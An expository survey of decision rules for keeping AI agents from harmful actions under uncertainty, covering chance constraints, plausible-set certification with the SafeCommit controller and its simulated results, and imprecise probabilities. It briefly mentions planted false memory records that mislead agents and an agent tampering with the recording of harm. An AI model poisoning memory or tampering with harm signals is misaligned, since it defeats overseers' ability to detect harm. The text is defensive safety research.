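The most-likely-world agent can fail Wald's criterion. Suppose the folder is as likely to be shared as disposable, and a directory listing looks old for 60% of disposable folders and 40% of shared ones. The most-likely-world agent deletes the folder when the listing looks old and otherwise leaves it alone. On average, this rule earns 0.6 if the folder is disposable and loses 40 if it is shared. An agent that always checks earns 0.8 if the folder is disposable and loses 0.2 if it is shared. Always checking is better in both worlds, so no probabilities for the two worlds could justify the first rule.

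Admissibility is easy to satisfy, though. "Always delete without checking" is admissible, because no other rule earns as much when the folder is disposable. It is the Bayes rule of an agent that is certain every folder is disposable, and such an agent can also satisfy Savage's postulates and avoid every Dutch book. These arguments are strong reasons for an agent to be consistent, but they give no reason to think its probabilities are accurate.

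### Adding a limit on the probability of harm

Even with correct probabilities, an averaging agent will accept a large risk for a large enough reward. If clearing the folder were worth 50 and no check were available, deleting at p = 0.3 would have an expected value of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. The agent would delete despite a 30% chance of destroying shared work. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) is motivated by this problem in safety-critical systems, where the policy with the highest expected reward may have an unacceptable chance of failure.

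A designer who won't accept such trades can add a chance constraint, an explicit limit on the probability of harm. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) presents a POMDP planner that does this. Given a set of failures and a limit Δ, the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected value among those that keep the probability of failure within Δ. With Δ at 1%, the agent above would leave the folder alone, whatever the reward for clearing it. An engineer may find Δ easier to choose than a penalty for harm, since industries such as aviation often already set a target failure probability.

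A limit on expected cost is weaker because, as *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out, it doesn't in general cap the probability of a violation. For example, an expected-cost limit of 1 allows either a guaranteed cost of 1 or a 1% chance of a cost of 100. But a chance constraint treats all failures alike, whether a robot grazes a wall or drives into it at full speed. Zhitnikov and Indelman mention measures that also account for how deep into an obstacle the robot might go.

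Zhitnikov and Indelman also object to checking a safety limit only as an average over what the agent might observe later. Suppose that after some action a sensor will report "clear" with probability 0.9, leaving no risk, or "unclear" with probability 0.1, leaving a 50% risk. The average is 5%, so the action passes a 5% limit even though the agent could end up facing a 50% risk. They instead require every belief the agent could reach to meet the limit, and their planner removes any action that could lead to a belief that violates it. This makes the agent more cautious, but the designer still has to decide how strict the limit should be at each depth of the tree, which *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) describes as an unanswered question.

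### Small risks over many steps

A limit on each step can permit a very high risk over a whole run. If an agent takes 25 actions and each has an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance that at least one does harm is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Bengio and colleagues give this figure to explain why even a safety filter that knew the true risk of every action failed often at a 10% limit in their simulated slot-machine task.

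This objection is much weaker against the sum itself than against per-step limits. If each action gains 1 point but carries a 10% risk of losing 100, the expected loss is about 10 points per action, so an agent that simply maximised expected value would refuse the first action.

The obvious fix is to limit the risk of the whole run. The probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the probabilities at each step (Boole's inequality), so a designer who wants to stay under 1% over 25 steps could allow 0.04% per step. That may be needlessly strict. It would stop a robot from passing a narrow doorway with a 0.8% chance of a collision, even if the rest of the route were an empty hall and the total risk stayed under 1%. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) instead puts a single limit on the total collision probability, so the planner can use most of the allowance at the doorway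 and very little elsewhere. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a robot crosses a grid and sometimes slips sideways. The chance of surviving a route is the product of the chances at each step, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can handle.

An agent with a budget for the run may also need to remember how much it has used. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) constrains the total safety cost of a run, so its policies may depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

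Someone still has to decide what counts as a run when setting the risk budget. An agent that takes a 1% risk of doing harm on each job has about a 95% chance of doing harm at least once in 300 independent jobs. A company that deploys thousands of copies should presumably set one budget for all of them together.

### When the right hypothesis is in the minority

In the committee from the first section, nine members put the risk at 1% and a tenth put it at 90%, so the average was 9.9%, just under the 10% limit. Averaging counts every member's estimate, so the other members can outweigh one who is right.

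A defender of averaging can reply that 9.9% is correct and that the limit is far too loose for a serious loss. If each member is equally likely to be right, then over many such committees about 9.9% of the approved actions will do harm. With the folder's payoffs and no way to check, the agent would refuse anything riskier than 1/101, so the tenth member would easily block the action. Even if the other members saw no risk, a member who put the risk at 90% could block the action with only about 1.1% of the total weight.

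I think this reply is right about the average case, but the worry remains. A true hypothesis with a weight of 0.5% would still be outweighed by the others, and its weight won't rise until some evidence favours it. Bengio and colleagues want a bound on the risk under the true hypothesis, whichever it is, and an average over the hypotheses can't provide one.

The average also doesn't show why the risk is 9.9%, which matters when the agent acts repeatedly. If all ten members of a second committee put the risk at 9.9%, independently for each action, the chance of at least one harm over 25 actions is about 93%. In the first committee, the same member's theory is right for every action. If that member is one of the nine, the chance of harm over 25 actions is about 22%. If it is the tenth, harm is practically certain, so the overall chance is about 30%.

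So the same figure for a single action can mean very different things for a run. The agent should also behave differently in the two cases, because a good test could settle the first committee's disagreement, while the second committee has none. An averaging agent that plans ahead can work this out because it keeps the separate hypotheses, but a safety filter that receives only the 9.9% cannot.

### When the evidence doesn't settle the prior

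All these calculations start from a prior that someone has to choose. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two worlds after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the observation is in one world than in the other. A directory listing that is equally likely for shared and disposable folders therefore does not change the odds. Two designers who start at p = 0.001 and p = 0.01 will then build agents that respond differently to the same listing, with one deleting the folder and the other checking it.

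The standard reply is that they will converge given enough evidence. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this for a list of distinct theories, one of which is true. If the prior gives the true theory some probability, and the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of the true theory tends to 1. The speed depends on the evidence. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the truth, a theory that starts with a probability of one in a thousand needs ten observations to reach about 50% and 17 to reach 99%. An agent that has to decide about a folder today may not get that many. Its observations also depend on its own actions, so they are rarely independent draws.

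No amount of ordinary data can distinguish some pairs of theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal means harm has occurred with the theory that it means harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Their predictions differ only when the recording fails, for instance because an agent has tampered with it.

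Another reply draws on Wald. If every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of such rules, a designer who refuses to name a prior may still end up with an agent that behaves as if it had one. Savage came to think that studying admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he didn't mean this with mathematical finality. In the folder example, an agent that always checks behaves like an averaging agent with any p between 0.002 and 0.8, so designers can disagree widely about p within that range and still choose the same behavior.

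Near the lower threshold, a small difference in p changes what the agent does. It deletes the folder without checking at p = 0.001 but checks first at p = 0.003. Among a thousand similar folders, a designer would expect one shared folder in the first case and three in the second, so it could take records of several thousand folders to tell the two apart with any confidence. Such records usually don't exist for rare disasters.

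## Acting only when every plausible world is safe

A plausible-set agent doesn't need to estimate whether one or three folders in a thousand are shared. If its set still includes a world where the folder is shared, it leaves the folder alone or checks it. Akewar and Ranjan built this rule into SafeCommit, a controller that sits between an agent and its tools, and proved a limit on how often an agent using it can do harm.

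### The rule and its guarantee

Let W be the plausible set, and let Γ(w) be the actions that the safety map marks as safe in world w. For each action a, the agent lists the worlds in W where a is unsafe:

U(a) = {w in W : a is not in Γ(w)}.

It certifies a only if this list is empty. Suppose the coverage is at least 1 − α when the agent acts. The probability that it takes a certified action that is in fact unsafe is then at most α, for two reasons:

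1. If the true world is in W and U(a) is empty, a is safe in the true world.
2. A certified action can therefore be unsafe only if the true world is outside W, which has a probability of at most α.

The proof doesn't use the probability of any single world or the size of the harm. It does assume that the agent can always list the true world as a candidate. Let β be the probability of a missing world, one that the agent never proposed. If the agent did propose the true world, it still drops it with probability at most α, so

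P(unsafe) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

With α = 5% and β = 2%, the exact bound is 6.9% and the simpler one is 7%. An agent can lower α by keeping more of the worlds on its list, but this doesn't reduce β. Both bounds also require a correct safety map. If the map wrongly marks the chosen action as safe in the true world with probability γ, the simpler bound becomes α + β + γ.

The guarantee limits the risk of harm averaged over all decisions, including those where the agent holds back. At α = 5%, an agent that acts in only one decision out of ten could therefore do harm half the times it acts. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so for a long run Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, as a designer can with a chance constraint.

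If the evidence contradicts every world on the list, the plausible set is empty and the rule certifies every action as safe, because no world remains in which an action could be unsafe. An implementation has to stop when this happens and treat the empty set as a sign that the list was wrong.

### Three worlds and two checks

In Akewar and Ranjan's full example, the agent has to delete the folder and then send a note that the job is done. The recipient's address comes from the agent's memory, and someone may have planted that record or later replaced it. The agent considers three worlds, and we assume that the folder is disposable in the third.

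| World | Deleting the folder | Sending the note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Folder disposable, address valid | safe | safe |
| 2. Folder shared, address valid | unsafe | safe |
| 3. Folder disposable, address false | safe | unsafe |

A most-likely-world agent that picked world 1 would delete the folder and send the note. SafeCommit certifies neither action, because the deletion is unsafe in world 2 and the note is unsafe in world 3. One probe could check who owns the folder and whether the path is a symbolic link, and another could look up the address in a staff directory. If the first probe shows that the folder is disposable, world 2 is ruled out and the agent may delete it. If the second shows that the address is valid, world 3 is ruled out and the agent may send the note. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either question.

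SafeCommit repeats the following steps:

1. Build the plausible set from the current evidence.
2. List the blocking worlds for each action. If some action has none, take the best certified action and stop.
3. Otherwise, score the available probes. If even the best one scores too low, fall back.
4. Run the best probe, add its result to the evidence and return to step 1. If the budget for probes or time has run out, fall back.

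When the agent can't act safely, it can wait if new evidence is coming, ask a person if it lacks authority rather than information, or give up if no acceptable action seems possible.

A probe's score is the expected weight of the blocking worlds it would remove, divided by its cost. If a probe would help several actions, its score counts only the action it helps most. Suppose worlds 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ownership check has an 80% chance of finding that the folder is disposable, which would remove the 0.2 weight that blocks deletion, so the expected reduction is 0.16. The address lookup has a 90% chance of removing the 0.1 weight that blocks the note, so the expected reduction is 0.09. If the two probes cost the same, the agent checks ownership first. If the ownership check cost twice as much as the lookup, the agent would look up the address first.

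Probabilities therefore re-enter the method here, but they only affect which probe the agent runs and when it gives up. Bad weights can't certify an action, but they can make the agent run useless probes or give up too soon. If a world with a weight of 0.001 is all that blocks the deletion, a check would almost certainly rule that world out, yet the expected reduction is only about 0.001. An agent whose minimum score is higher than that would fall back without checking. Counting the blocking worlds instead of weighing them, which Akewar and Ranjan's definition also allows, would avoid this.

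The list of three worlds omits a fourth, in which the folder is shared and the address is false. If that world is the true one, the ownership check shows that the folder is shared, which eliminates worlds 1 and 3. Only world 2 is left, where sending the note is safe, so the agent sends it to the wrong person, even though the check was accurate and the agent followed the rule. If the list had included the fourth world, the agent would have had to look up the address before sending the note.

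Sometimes an ordinary step towards the goal can serve as the probe. In Rakow's example of the turning car, the colour sensor is wrong at a distance, so a car that trusts it believes turning is safe exactly when it isn't. But the car can first drive one square forward, where it sees the colour correctly. A car that treated both a fast and a slow oncoming car as plausible could take this step, which is safe in both worlds, and then decide whether to turn.

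### How SafeCommit did in simulation

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator they wrote. Each episode has three possible actions and three to six candidate worlds, one of which is true. Every world has a score for how badly it fits the evidence, and a false world can get a deceptively good score. A probe reveals, without error, whether a particular world is the true one.

The simulation used 10 random seeds, each with 2,000 episodes to set the threshold for keeping a world and another 4,000 to test the agents. With α = 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest of the true worlds' 2,000 scores. The agents could use at most two probes per episode. In the main experiment, the true world was always on the list.

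| Agent | Unsafe commits | Tasks completed | Fell back | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the best-supported world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Falls back if the top scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| One random check, then the best guess | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

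Falling back when the evidence between possible worlds looked close didn't help much. An agent that did this acted in 67.3% of episodes, and 29% of its actions were unsafe. Misleading evidence can strongly favor the wrong world, and the agent then acts instead of falling back.

SafeCommit without probes was safe mainly because it often did nothing. It acted in 47.2% of episodes, and 5.3% of its actions were unsafe, slightly more than α. The guarantee still holds because it covers all episodes, including those in which SafeCommit didn't act. With one probe allowed, it completed 95.1% of tasks and fell back in 2.4% of episodes. With two, it completed 97.4% and never fell back, and allowing four made no difference. Unsafe commits stayed at 2.6% throughout.

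An agent that made one random check cut unsafe commits by 36.4 percentage points, 94% of SafeCommit's reduction, so most of the improvement came from checking at all. However, this agent chose which world to check from the same calibrated plausible set. The experiment therefore can't show how well a simple "look once, then guess" rule would do without that set.

The results by type of memory failure show where choosing the right probe mattered.

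| Memory failure | Unsafe commits, best-supported world | Unsafe commits, one random check | Unsafe commits, SafeCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | 24.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Conflicting records | 25.5% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Planted false record | 62.5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Changed permission | 51.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

SafeCommit beats the random check by 7 points when records conflict and by less than 1 point in each of the other cases. When records conflict, a random check may examine a world unrelated to the disagreement about what is safe.

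A stricter α made SafeCommit safer and required few extra probes. At α = 1%, it made an unsafe commit in 0.6% of episodes, completed 99.4% of tasks, and used 0.68 probes per episode. At α = 10%, it made an unsafe commit in 4.8% of episodes, completed 95.2% of tasks, and used 0.50 probes per episode. The agent with one random check had the same rates of unsafe commits and completed tasks as SafeCommit at α = 10%, but used 0.64 probes per episode. The stricter α requires so few extra probes only because the simulated probes are always available and always right.

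In a separate experiment, Akewar and Ranjan removed the true world from the list in some episodes.

| True world missing | Unsafe commits | Bound α + β | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 97.4% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 96.1% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 93.8% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 89.9% |

Unsafe commits rose by about 0.7 points for each additional point of missing worlds. The agent never fell back in these runs, so its caution gave no protection. Once the true world was missing, the remaining worlds could all agree on a wrong action. More probes would only have helped the agent choose among false worlds.

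These tests did not include an averaging agent. Akewar and Ranjan describe a "soft" certificate, which adds up the weights of the worlds where an action is unsafe and allows the action if the total is small enough. This would be close to an averaging agent with a limit on the probability of harm, but they report no results for it. *PROVISO* (2026) describes another natural alternative. It also intervenes after an agent has proposed an action and before the action runs, but it commits whichever action has the highest estimated value, based on both safety and usefulness.

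*SafeCommit* is a preprint, and Akewar and Ranjan present the simulation as a proof of concept. They wrote a generator to produce the episodes and their candidate worlds, and specified the safety maps by hand. The 41.2% figure depends on how often they made a false world look convincing, so it does not estimate how often real agents err. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and what happens when the assumption that the list of worlds is complete fails. Whether a real system could build a complete list from messy records is still untested.

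### Why an agent that must never do harm has to follow the rule

The two-step proof shows that certification is enough for safety. It is also necessary for an agent that must never do harm. Moses (2016) proves a general form of this, the knowledge of preconditions principle, in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. The principle states that if a fact must be true whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that fact whenever it takes the action.

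Under Moses's definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the agent would have exactly the information it has now. Those situations form a plausible set that always includes the actual situation, so an action is certified if the agent knows it is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a folder without knowing that the folder is disposable. Then in another possible situation, it has the same information but the folder is shared. What the agent does depends only on its information, so it deletes the folder there too, which violates the requirement to delete only disposable folders.

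This result applies to every kind of agent in this comparison. If an averaging agent never deletes a shared folder in any possible situation, then it deletes a folder only when its information rules out that the folder is shared, even if its program contains no list of worlds. Moses's definition of knowledge describes the agent from the outside, so it applies even to a ten-line program.

He illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and can't check her balance, so it doesn't pay her. The bank's rule depends only on her balance, not on whether the machine can check it, so paying her would have been allowed. But a machine that paid without checking balances would also pay some customers with empty accounts. Refusing Alice is a mistake in hindsight,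 but a machine that always obeys the rule couldn't have avoided it without more information.

The principle requires that the agent's information fully determine whether it acts. An agent that picks actions at random, as many agents built on language models do, meets this condition only if the random draw counts as part of its information.

### Why the probabilities drop out

The principle concerns a single action, but planners for POMDPs face the same issue over a sequence of actions. In a POMDP with goal states and bad states, a belief is "winning" if some policy starting from it reaches a goal with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) builds on an earlier result that whether a belief is winning depends only on which states have positive probability, not on how likely each one is.

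If a policy could lead to a bad state from some possible starting state, its total probability of harm is that starting state's probability times a positive number, plus whatever the other starting states add. If that starting state is less likely, the total is smaller but still not zero. A folder that is shared with probability 0.001 is therefore no different from one that is shared with probability 0.1 when the requirement is zero risk.

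The planner has to look for a single policy that works in every possible state, even if it knows a safe policy for each one. Deleting the folder is safe if it is disposable, and leaving it alone is safe if it is shared, but an agent that can't tell which case it is in can't follow both policies.

The agent also has to look more than one action ahead. Moving the folder to a disk that the server wipes at midnight does no immediate harm, but it makes losing the files certain if the agent can't move the folder back in time. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) counts an action as allowed only if it is guaranteed to lead to another winning set of possible states, and shows that any policy that wins with probability 1 must use only allowed actions. A safety map for single actions gives the same protection only if it takes later consequences into account.

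Junges and colleagues use this idea to build a shield, a filter that blocks any action that might lead out of the winning sets. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or rewards. The shield can restrict any reinforcement-learning agent, including one that is still exploring.

*Revelations* (2024) shows that, in these models, if policies can stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy stays safe with probability exactly 1. So if no perfectly safe policy exists, no policy can reduce the risk below some fixed positive level. The same isn't true of reaching a goal, where policies can have a chance of success arbitrarily close to 1 even if none succeeds with probability exactly 1.

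These results all concern a risk of exactly zero, but real evidence seldom rules out a harmful world completely. An agent that kept every possible world could rarely certify anything, so SafeCommit drops some worlds and accepts a risk of α.

### When the agent may take some risk

An agent that is allowed to take some risk doesn't have to know that its action is safe. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, give an example in which Alice and Bob must act together. When Alice acts, Bob must act too with a probability of at least 95%. She sends him two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob acts if at least one arrives, and he sends back a "yes" or a "no", which has the same chance of getting lost. Alice acts whatever she hears. Bob acts with her 99% of the time, so the pair meets the requirement. But in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% of cases, Alice receives Bob's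 "no" and acts even though she is certain that he won't.

A limit on the overall risk therefore allows an agent to take an action that its own evidence shows to be harmful, as long as it does so rarely. Zamir and Moses prove that, under an independence condition that they think holds in most practical cases, the agent's average confidence when it acts equals the actual probability that the required fact is true. If an action is safe 99% of the time, the agent's average doubt is 1%, so its doubt can reach 10% in at most a tenth of the cases where it acts.

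Plausible sets are still a good basis for such an agent. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study an agent that wants a guarantee of the form "with probability at least 1 − α, this action will be worth at least v", with v as high as possible on average. They prove two results:

- Suppose the agent knows only a set that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, and α is below one half. Then maximin over the set gives the best guarantee that holds for every probability distribution consistent with that coverage.
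- Even an agent that knows the full distribution loses nothing by using maximin over a set, provided someone has designed the set well.

Maximin differs from certification, as the folder example showed, but the two agree if every safe action is worth 1 and every unsafe action is worth 0. An action then has a worst case of 1 only if it is safe in every world of the set, so maximin picks a certified action whenever there is one. If there is none, every action has a worst case of 0 and maximin can't choose between them, so the agent still needs a fallback.

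The second result depends on which worlds the designer leaves out. The best set for this purpose isn't always the set of the most likely worlds. Suppose the possibilities are as follows, with α = 5%:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Folder disposable, note should go to Ana | 0.90 |
| Folder shared, note should go to Ana | 0.04 |
| Folder disposable, note should go to Ben | 0.03 |
| Folder disposable, note should go to Chloe | 0.03 |

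An agent that adds worlds in order of probability until it reaches 95% keeps the shared-folder world, so it can't delete. But it could drop that world and keep the other three worlds, which have a total probability of 96%. Deletion is safe in all three, so the agent can correctly promise a payoff of +1 with at least 95% probability.

With the original payoffs, this guarantee is a bad reason to delete, because deleting has an expected value of 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 100 = −3.04. The guarantee limits how often the agent does badly but not how much it loses, so Kiyani and colleagues' agent would delete even if the loss were a million.

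They also compared their method with an averaging agent, which the SafeCommit tests did not include. A neural network classified chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and the agent then chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. The averaging agent had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 cases. At α = 2%, the set-based method reduced this to under 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second test, on film recommendations with α = 5%, the method recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2, and its average utility was 15% lower.

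The scoring explains part of the averaging agent's poor record in the X-ray test. For a healthy patient, no action scored 10 and further tests scored 4. For a COVID-19 patient, no action scored 0 and further tests scored 8. If these are the only two possibilities and the patient has COVID-19 with probability p, the agent prefers tests when

4(1 − p) + 8p > 10(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 43%. If missing a case scored −100 instead of 0, the agent would order tests whenever p was above about 5%. The experiment shows that a set-based agent can avoid serious mistakes that the utilities understate. It doesn't show that an averaging agent with utilities that reflect the harm would make them.

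Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee also holds only on average across patients, so the method can take more risk with some patients than with others. They acknowledge that a user may want a separate guarantee for each group of patients, each true condition or each action. A guarantee for each action would stop an agent that seldom acts from often being wrong when it does.

Andrews and Chen (2025) independently reached a similar result in *Certified Decisions*. They consider any method that recommends an action together with an upper limit on its loss, where the limit holds with probability at least 1 − α. The worlds in which the action's loss stays within the limit form a set that contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set gives a limit that is at least as low. So a designer who wants such a guarantee need only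 consider worst-case choices over sets.

This approach also helps counter the tendency to choose actions that a model overrates. Andrews and Chen applied it to choosing which language model should answer a query. In some cases, a language model with a lower estimated payoff had a better guarantee than the top-rated one because its payoff was estimated more precisely.

They also show how to connect α to the size of the harm. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and a safe default action has a known loss of C. If the agent takes a recommended action only when its guaranteed limit is no higher than C, its expected loss is at most

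C + α(1 − C).

In the folder example, leaving the folder alone is the safe default, and destroying a shared folder is 100 points worse. An agent that deletes only with such a guarantee therefore loses at most 100α points per folder on average, compared with leaving every folder alone. At α = 5% that is 5 points, which is a lot to risk for a gain of 1. At α = 0.2% it is 0.2 points, the same as the penalty for a check. If the loss were 1,000 points, α would have to be 0.02% to give the same protection. The agent can apply its rule without knowing how bad the harm would be, but the designer needs at least a rough idea to choose α.

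## Using a set of probability distributions

A designer may know roughly how likely a harm is without being able to give one number. Suppose one audit of a file server suggests that one old folder in a thousand is shared, another suggests one in ten, and nobody knows which audit to trust. An averaging agent has to combine these estimates into a single p, but an agent with a credal set reasons with every value from 0.001 to 0.1.

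Even precise numbers can lead to a credal set. Suppose an agent loses files only if the ownership record is wrong and the backup also fails, and each of these has a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.01%. If a single fault always causes both, it is 1%. A designer who doesn't know how the two are related knows only that

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

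which here allows anything from 0 to 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists this among the reasons for using sets of distributions, since any single figure would assume a relationship for which there is no evidence.

### Ellsberg's urn and the lower expectation

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of four bets pays $1 if the marble is one of certain colours.

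| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No averaging agent has both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Together, the preferences also violate Savage's second postulate, which implies that adding a $1 payout for yellow to both bets shouldn't change which bet is better.

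The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows this pattern. The agent has a credal set M and ranks each action f by its *lower expectation*, the smallest expected value it has under any distribution in the set:

E̲(f) = min over μ in M of E_μ[f].

The lower expectations are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "blue or yellow", so the agent prefers red to blue and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from postulates somewhat weaker than Savage's, so it has the same kind of foundation as averaging.

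The evidence from the urn is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern has held up in many experiments, but some later ones found it less often. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, and a suspicious agent with ordinary probabilities could make the same choices.

The statistician Peter Walley described an agent's lower expectation for a ticket as the most it would pay for it, and its upper expectation as the least it would sell it for. If a ticket pays $1 when the folder is shared and p is between 0.001 and 0.1, the agent will buy for up to a tenth of a cent and sell for 10 cents or more. At prices in between, it does neither. An averaging agent always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, so knowing too little never gives it a reason to decline both.

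The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an agent can be in this position without any failure of introspection or lack of computing power, because the evidence itself doesn't support one number. An averaging agent may give a probability of 0.5 both to a coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses and to a coin nobody has tossed, although it knows far more about the first. Defenders of averaging reply that the agent does represent the difference, because one more toss would barely change its estimate for the familiar coin but would change the other estimate a good deal. The agent can use this difference to decide which coin to study, but the difference doesn't give it a reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin.

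### Four rules for the folder

With p anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the three actions in the folder example have these expected values.

| Action | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −9.1 | 0.899 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.7 | 0.799 |

A credal set doesn't tell the agent what to do with these ranges. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules, four of which matter here:

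- Maximin over expected values picks the action with the highest lower expectation.
- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, permits an action if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
- *Maximality*, Walley's rule, permits an action unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- *Interval dominance* permits an action unless the lowest expected value of some alternative is above its own highest.

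Under maximin, the agent checks, because the worst expected value of checking is 0.7, against 0 for leaving the folder and −9.1 for deleting it. The other rules all permit the agent to delete the folder without checking. Deleting is E-admissible because it is the best action for any p below 0.002. It is maximal because no alternative beats it at p = 0.001. Interval dominance also permits deleting, since its highest value, 0.899, is above the 0.7 that checking guarantees. These rules exclude only leaving the folder alone, which is worse than checking throughout the range.

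An agent can therefore represent its ignorance accurately and still destroy shared work. It has to pick one of the permitted actions, and the rules don't determine which. If it chooses the one with the highest possible expected value, it deletes the folder.

So the protection has to come from the decision rule. In the second step of Levi's theory, the agent applies further conditions that depend on its values. If one such condition is maximin, which selects the permitted action with the best worst case, the agent checks. A designer could also forbid any action whose highest probability of harm across the set exceeds a limit. A 1% limit would block deletion here, because p could be as high as 10%. Maximin protects the folder only if the set includes a high enough p. If p ranged from 0.001 to 0.0015, the lowest expected value would be about 0.85 for deleting and 0.80 for checking, so a maximin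 agent would delete without checking, as an averaging agent would.

The permissive rules agree about the folder, but they can differ in other cases. Troffaes proves that, after removing any action that is never better and sometimes worse than another, every E-admissible action is maximal and every maximal action survives interval dominance. His example uses a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

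| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Maximin picks bet 5, which pays 2.35 on either heads or tails. E-admissibility rules out that bet because, for every probability of heads, at least one of bets 1, 2 and 3 has an expected value of 2.4 or more. Troffaes adds that an agent could choose bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%, which gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever side comes up. He takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. The argument is less persuasive for a designer who cares about the worst single outcome, since the mixture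 can pay nothing, while bet 5 always pays 2.35.

Troffaes (2024), in *Decisions*, warns that a designer applying E-admissibility has to test more than the ends of the range. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.9. Deleting is best at 0.001 and leaving the folder is best at 0.9, so a program that tested only those two values would exclude checking, even though checking is best for every p between 0.002 and 0.8. Maximin also goes wrong with a range this wide. Checking now has a worst expected value of −0.1, so a maximin agent leaves the folder alone and never finds out what is in it.

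### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think an ideally rational agent would never have a credal set. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks what an agent would do if someone offered it two bets on rain, one right after the other. The agent knows about both bets in advance and learns nothing about the weather between them.

| Choice | Rain | No rain | Expected value if rain is 10% to 80% likely |
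|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Accept only B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An averaging agent accepts at least one bet, because A is favourable when rain is less than 60% likely and B is favourable when it is more than 40% likely. An agent that judges each bet separately by its lower expectation refuses both and misses a guaranteed $5. E-admissibility and maximality also permit refusing both when applied to one bet at a time. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and he looks for a rule that forbids it without giving up the credal set.

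One option is to bet as if the probability of rain were 45%, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

The agent could instead narrow its beliefs when it acts, so that refusing A leaves it with a range of 60% to 80% and it accepts B. But refusing A gives it no evidence about the weather, just as deciding to wear a raincoat would give it no reason to be more confident of rain.

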